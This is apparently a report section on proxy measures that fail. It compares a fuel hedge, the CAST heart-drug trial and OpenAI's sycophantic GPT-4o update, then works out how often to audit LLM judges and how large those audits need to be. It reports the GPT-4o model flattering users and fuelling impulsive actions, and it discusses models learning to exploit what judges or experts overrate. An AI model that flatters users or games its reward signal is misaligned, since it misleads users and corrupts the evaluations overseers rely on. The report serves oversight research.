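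A broader set of easily measured signals might not have helped much either. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood flow to the heart were about as common with the drugs as with placebo, but patients on the drugs were more likely to die of them. An individual doctor would also have had trouble seeing the difference. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. Since all the patients had survived heart attacks, one more death would not have looked unusual.

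The trial's safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989, and the organisers stopped the use of encainide and flecainide later that month. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs at the time. The trial's death rate can't be applied to all of them, because many had other heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made this mistake, applying the result to patients unlike those in the trial.

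The trial continued with moricizine, but the organisers stopped that part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both stages, attributes this to excess deaths from heart problems in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of a long-term benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

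The misleading proxy may not fully explain why doctors used the drugs so widely. Maloney writes that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk of dangerous rhythms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the case is mainly an example of the drug industry's influence on research. If so, companies had a financial reason to keep relying on the proxy, and better statistics alone might not have changed that.

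### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

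OpenAI trains ChatGPT models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible proxy because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

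A modest change in the weights of reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose flattery raises an answer's score for user approval by 3 points and lowers its score on the main reward by 2. If user approval has 30% of the weight and the main reward has 70%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.5 points. If user approval has 45%, flattery raises it by 0.25 points, and training makes the model more flattering even though neither signal has become less accurate. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

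The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment is that several of them may have contributed to the problem. There was no published comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so the evidence about the cause is weaker than in the controlled training experiments.

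Before the release, OpenAI collected three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

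OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If flattery earns a thumbs-up during training, it will probably earn one in the test too, so a larger test would not have removed this bias.

The testers' impressions were the closest thing OpenAI had to expert judgement of the new model, and they correctly suggested a problem. But they were vague and few, and the company had no rule for weighing them against favourable numbers. Always following testers would also hold back many good updates if they often feel that a new model is slightly off, and OpenAI does not say how often they had raised such concerns before.

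OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves models. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if the A/B tests look good. The company said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else.

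OpenAI also planned to change the reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, so the change may not help a user who stays satisfied with a model that keeps reinforcing a harmful belief.

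### How the breakdowns differed

| | Fuel hedge | Heart drugs | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Price of WTI | Number of premature beats | Thumbs ratings and users' preferences |
| True target | Cost of jet fuel | Survival | Answers that are good for the user |
| Earlier evidence for the proxy | WTI usually within $5 of Brent | More beats, higher risk of sudden death | A thumbs-down usually meant a real fault |
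| Cause of failure | Glut of oil at Cushing | Drugs removed the beats and raised deaths | Training rewarded agreeable answers |
| Who could have seen it | Anyone who compared prices | Only someone with a control group | Expert testers, in part |
| What revealed it | Market prices and fuel bills | A randomised trial with about 1,500 patients on these drugs or placebo | Release to all users |
| Time taken | Weeks to a few months | About two years from the start of the trial | Two days after the full release |

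None of the sources gives a correlation between proxy and target from before the failure. A price gap of less than $5 is not a correlation, and a risk factor can identify patients in danger while predicting individual deaths poorly. So an overseer can't use these cases to judge whether a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safer than one with 0.7. Even an exact correlation would have been the wrong measure for the heart drugs, because it would have described what happens without treatment.

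The fuel hedge was the easiest to monitor, because an airline receives its fuel bills anyway and prices for both crude oils are public. It was harder to tell whether the gap between those prices would last. For the heart drugs, measuring the target directly was slow, expensive and risky for patients, but no amount of data on premature beats could have replaced it.

OpenAI found its problem quickly, partly because flattery is easy to notice once millions of people are using a model. A subtler fault, such as medical advice that sounds careful but is slightly worse than before, might not become obvious in a weekend. OpenAI also confirmed the problem only by releasing the updated model. An expert review of its answers before release would have exposed far fewer people to the model.

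A second proxy helps only if it does not share the first one's flaw. Brent was a useful replacement for WTI because the pipeline shortage at Cushing did not hold down Brent's price. The A/B test did not protect OpenAI because users in the test could reward flattery, just as the users behind the training signal had.

### Failures that nobody writes up

These three cases were chosen because the proxies failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail or the risk for a typical judge model or test suite. The same number of well-known failures could appear if 3 proxies in 10 broke down, or if 3 in 3,000 did and no one wrote about the ones that worked.

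The records probably also make failures look easier to detect than they are, because people can write about a failure only after somebody discovers it. If nobody had funded CAST, the extra deaths could have continued for years among patients whom doctors already expected to be at high risk. The two days that OpenAI needed are a poor guide to how long problems in other models last, because failures that remain hidden have no detection time.

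Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer too. A price gap of $10 looks like an obvious reason to change a hedge once the gap has reached $29.70, but some earlier gaps may have closed before anyone needed to act. An overseer judging a warning sign has to know how often it appeared when nothing was wrong.

Records that include the successes would be better evidence. Hicks's calculations for Treasury bill futures come closer because they cover every year from 1976 to 1979, good and bad. Southwest has to report the ineffective part of its hedges every quarter, so its accounts contain a $24 million gain from 2010 as well as an $85 million loss from 2011. With similar reports from many airlines, a researcher could estimate how often fuel hedges fail and by how much. A similar estimate for AI would require companies to publish comparisons between their automated ratings and expert judgement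 for every model they release, including those that caused no trouble.

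## How often to pay for the true measurement

An overseer usually can't predict when a proxy will stop tracking its target, but can limit how long the failure goes unnoticed by repeating the true measurement from time to time. In an audit, experts review a sample of outputs that a judge model has already rated. Auditing is like rebalancing a hedge in that doing it often costs a lot, while doing it rarely gives an unnoticed failure more time to do harm.

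The interval rule and the sample sizes below are this report's own calculations from standard formulas.

### A rule for the interval

Suppose an audit costs A, the proxy has a chance h of breaking in any month, and a break costs L a month until someone finds it. With an audit every T months, the overseer pays A/T a month for audits. A break can happen at any point between two audits, so on average it lasts T/2 months before the next audit and costs LT/2. The total monthly cost is

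A/T + hLT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2A/(hL)).

If an audit costs $5,000, the chance of a break is 5% a month and an undetected break costs $40,000 a month, the best interval between audits is √(10,000/2,000), or about 2.2 months. Audits and undetected breaks then each cost about $2,240 a month, for a total of about $4,470. The total would be $6,000 a month with monthly audits and $5,250 with an audit every four months.

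The overseer will rarely know h well, but the rule uses the square root of h, so a wrong estimate raises the total cost fairly little. If breaks are four times as common as the overseer thinks, audits are half as frequent as they should be, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

Computer engineers use the same rule to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the time between saves as √(2Cμ), where C is the time one save takes and μ is the average time between errors.

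The rule assumes that breaks come at random and at a constant rate, that every audit finds any existing break, and that the loss then stops immediately. It also assumes that the interval is short compared with the average time between breaks, which is 20 months in the example. Dropping this last assumption changes the best interval in the example only from 2.2 months to 2.3. The same formula works for slow drift if the monthly loss grows steadily after each correction, with hL replaced by the rate of growth.

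Audits should be more frequent if they can miss a break. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, study a factory process whose faults show up only on inspection, and allow for both missed faults and false alarms. If an inspection misses a fault with probability β and false alarms are cheap, their formula for a long production run multiplies the interval by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). In the example, audits that miss one break in five should therefore take place every 1.8 months. This assumes each audit has an independent chance of finding the break, so more audits won't help if the experts can't recognise the fault at all.

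### Calendar or threshold

An overseer can't easily copy a hedger's no-trade band, because seeing how far the proxy has drifted already takes a paid audit.

*Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market With Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (Abel, Eberly and Panageas, 2013) analyses a similar problem. A consumer pays to find out what a stock portfolio is worth and pays again to move money out of it. If the fixed cost of moving money is small enough, the consumer eventually checks at constant intervals. If it is large, the best time for the next check always depends on the consumer's finances. An earlier version (Abel, Eberly and Panageas, 2009) adds that the constant interval can be long even when a check costs very little. The same is true of the audit rule, under which an audit should still come about a week after the last one even if it costs $50 instead of $5,000.

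By analogy, a fixed schedule suits an overseer who can repair the proxy cheaply. If a repair means retraining a model or withdrawing a product, a slightly worrying audit may justify only scheduling the next audit sooner.

Some warnings arrive without an audit, such as a provider's announcement of a new judge model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to retest a judge against human labels whenever the provider updates it. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system in which experts re-check the judge on recent outputs at each major version. If re-checks like these caught half of all breaks immediately, the scheduled audits in the example could be 3.2 months apart.

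A provider can also change a judge without saying so. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a cheap test in which the judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled, called "anchors". Since the anchors never change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. Li simulated a silent switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the test caught the switch in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five new outputs. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 new outputs, it caught the switch in only four of 60 runs.

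Netflix used an LLM judge to check short explanations of its recommendations, and compared the judge with human raters every week (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). At least three people rated each of about 300 new explanations per week. An alert would go off if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority fell more than two standard deviations below a typical rater's. No alert went off during a five-week test on tens of millions of members. Five weeks is too short to show how often such a judge fails, and Kong and colleagues say they can't tell how the system would behave over years.

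### How judges age

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, agreeing less with people because the cases it sees have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift*.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers written by the same model. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B, then assessed answers from newer, stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B.

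All nine combinations of judge model and training method did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, whatever the judge's age. Judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on the older answers, which is better evidence of ageing. The newer judges were also nearly as good on the older answers, and sometimes better.

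In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training, by up to 10.2 points. A company that tests a judge on questions the judge was trained on will therefore overrate it.

These results support an audit whenever the company replaces the model under evaluation. They don't show how quickly a large general-purpose judge becomes outdated or give a monthly break rate for the interval rule. All the judges were specially trained, and both the judges and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

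### What a small audit can detect

A standard method by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the number of reviews needed to notice a fall in correlation. It converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). With n pairs of scores, each from an expert and the judge, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation. To detect a fall from r₁ to r₂ in 80% of cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overseer needs

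n = 3 + ( (1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂) )².

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.7, z drops from 1.47 to 0.87 and n is 25. The table also gives the cost at $500 an hour and five minutes per review, which are the figures for medical experts in *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026).

| Fall in correlation | Pairs of scores needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 25 | $1,040 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 60 | $2,500 |
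| 0.9 to 0.85 | 172 | $7,170 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 81 | $3,380 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 112 | $4,670 |

Small audits work best for judges whose scores start out highly correlated with the true measurement. Many correlations measured in practice are nearer 0.6, and detecting a fall of 0.2 from there takes more than four times as many reviews as detecting the same fall from 0.9.

The formula assumes that the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution and that the overseer knows the original correlation exactly. If the 0.9 is an estimate from 100 earlier reviews, the new audit needs 31 pairs instead of 25. The audit should also compare average scores, because a constant offset doesn't change the correlation.

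At these prices, $5,000 buys 120 reviews, enough to almost never miss a fall from 0.9 to 0.7. But smaller audits are better value if such large falls are the main danger. If each false alarm costs another $5,000 to investigate, and the break rate and losses are the same as in the earlier example, the total cost is about $4,600 a month with 120 reviews every 2.3 months. With 25 reviews about every four weeks, it is about $2,800, even though each audit misses one break in five.

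More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company that audits every 2.2 months has a 24% chance of at least one in a year, and one that audits monthly has a 46% chance. In Li's simulations, a monitor that repeated an ordinary test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed. Li instead used a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the overseer looks. Its false-alarm rate was 3% on both datasets.

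### What a small audit misses

An audit can reliably detect a fall in correlation yet provide almost no evidence about rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 3,000 answers has a 5% chance of containing none. Experts would therefore have to review about 3,000 answers and find no failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At the medical prices above, this would cost $125,000.

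| Expert reviews without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the plan allows for one failure in the sample, it needs about 4,700 reviews. The reviewers must also recognise every failure they see.

Experts can find many failures more cheaply by reviewing only the answers that the judge flags. But this can't rule out failures that the judge doesn't flag, and those are the main reason for an audit.

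Reading the outputs can also reveal faults that no score measures. Reviewers at Netflix repeatedly found explanations that passed every required criterion but were still confusing. Kong and colleagues say that such patterns can leave the agreement figures unchanged, and that the company's writers revised the guidelines when a pattern recurred.

### Cheaper audits

*Metric Match* is a way to choose which outputs the experts see. Several models other than the judge first rate every output. The method then draws 20 random samples of the outputs and measures how closely the judge agrees with these models on each sample. It sends the experts only the sample where this agreement is closest to that on the full set.

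Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using samples of 5 to 50 outputs. Compared with random sampling, it lowered the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. If an audit costs 32.5% less, then under the interval rule the time between audits should be 18% shorter, and the total cost of audits and undetected breaks also falls by 18%.

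*Metric Match* beat a random sample in only 53.8% of individual trials, though, and the advantage had almost disappeared with 50 outputs. The average error fell by much more than that win rate suggests, so the method probably helps mainly by avoiding very unrepresentative samples. Its sample is also no longer fully random, so an overseer who uses it in prediction-powered inference risks bias.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate instead of the judge's reliability. They use the expert reviews to set plausible ranges for the share of real failures that the judge flags and the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. They then find the failure rate that best fits all the expert and judge labels while keeping both shares within their ranges. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error.

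The method reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with alternatives including prediction-powered inference. A version that sorts outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when there were few expert labels. Matching the largest of these reductions by adding labels instead would take about 10% and 43% more expert labels, respectively. The same labels are used to set the ranges and in the final estimate, which Shen and colleagues' theory does not cover.

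When failures are rare, small errors in estimating the judge's false-alarm rate matter most. Suppose 0.1% of answers are failures, and the judge flags 90% of them and 1% of the good answers. An overseer who thinks the judge flags only 0.9% of good answers will estimate a failure rate of 0.21%, twice the true figure. An overseer who has the false-alarm rate right but thinks the judge catches only 80% of failures will estimate 0.11%. A cheaper statistical method therefore still needs many expert reviews of ordinary, harmless answers to measure the false-alarm rate accurately.

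### Why the outputs must be current

Li's anchors reveal changes in the judge but not in the model, because the model never rewrites them. If the model learns a template that the judge overrates, the anchor scores stay the same. To detect this, the overseer has to sample the model's current answers.

The judge that is more accurate on fixed data can be the worse one to train with. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size studied than judges that didn't when tested on a fixed set of examples, but the order often reversed when the judges supplied the reward in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise found that a reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark was a much worse guide to training results than its accuracy on the training prompts.

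An overseer could try to reuse old reviews by giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this to retrain a reward model at intervals during training, and reports significantly better summaries and chatbot answers. But old reviews become less useful as the model changes. By a standard approximation, n old reviews are worth n/(1 + χ²) new ones, where χ² is the measure of policy change in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. If a model now produces only the top-rated tenth of its old answers, χ² is 9 and 1,000 old reviews are worth 100 new ones. Old reviews don't cover answers the model never gave before.

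Checking current outputs can also show that the proxy has not drifted from the truth. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's ratings using answers from four other models, then used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B. An answer key gave the true result for all 25,600 answers in each training run. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. Most tasks have no answer key, so an overseer would need experts to check a sample of the answers.

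### When audit results go back into training

Developers can use audit results to repair a judge, but they need new reviews to test the repair. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions on the same 25 expert reviews, and every version has a true correlation of 0.7. If their random errors are independent, the best version will appear to have a correlation of about 0.85, but its expected correlation on new reviews will still be about 0.7.

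Netflix tested the judge against each week's reviews before adding them to the data for tuning it. This order keeps the tests independent of the tuning, as long as each test uses new outputs.

If the company trains the model itself on the experts' scores, having the same experts score new outputs is not enough. The model can learn whatever the experts overrate, such as a confident tone, and they will then overrate the new outputs too, much as users did in OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update.

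The overseer can keep some reviews out of training entirely, preferably reviews by different experts. If it holds back half of all reviews, each independent review costs twice as much, and the interval rule makes the best interval 41% longer.

Training can also adapt to an audit without using any of its scores. Suppose an audit catches a faulty model 80% of the time, and a developer whose model fails makes small changes and tries again. If the fault remains, there is a 67% chance that a faulty version will pass within five attempts. The overseer should therefore count failed attempts and require stronger evidence after each one.
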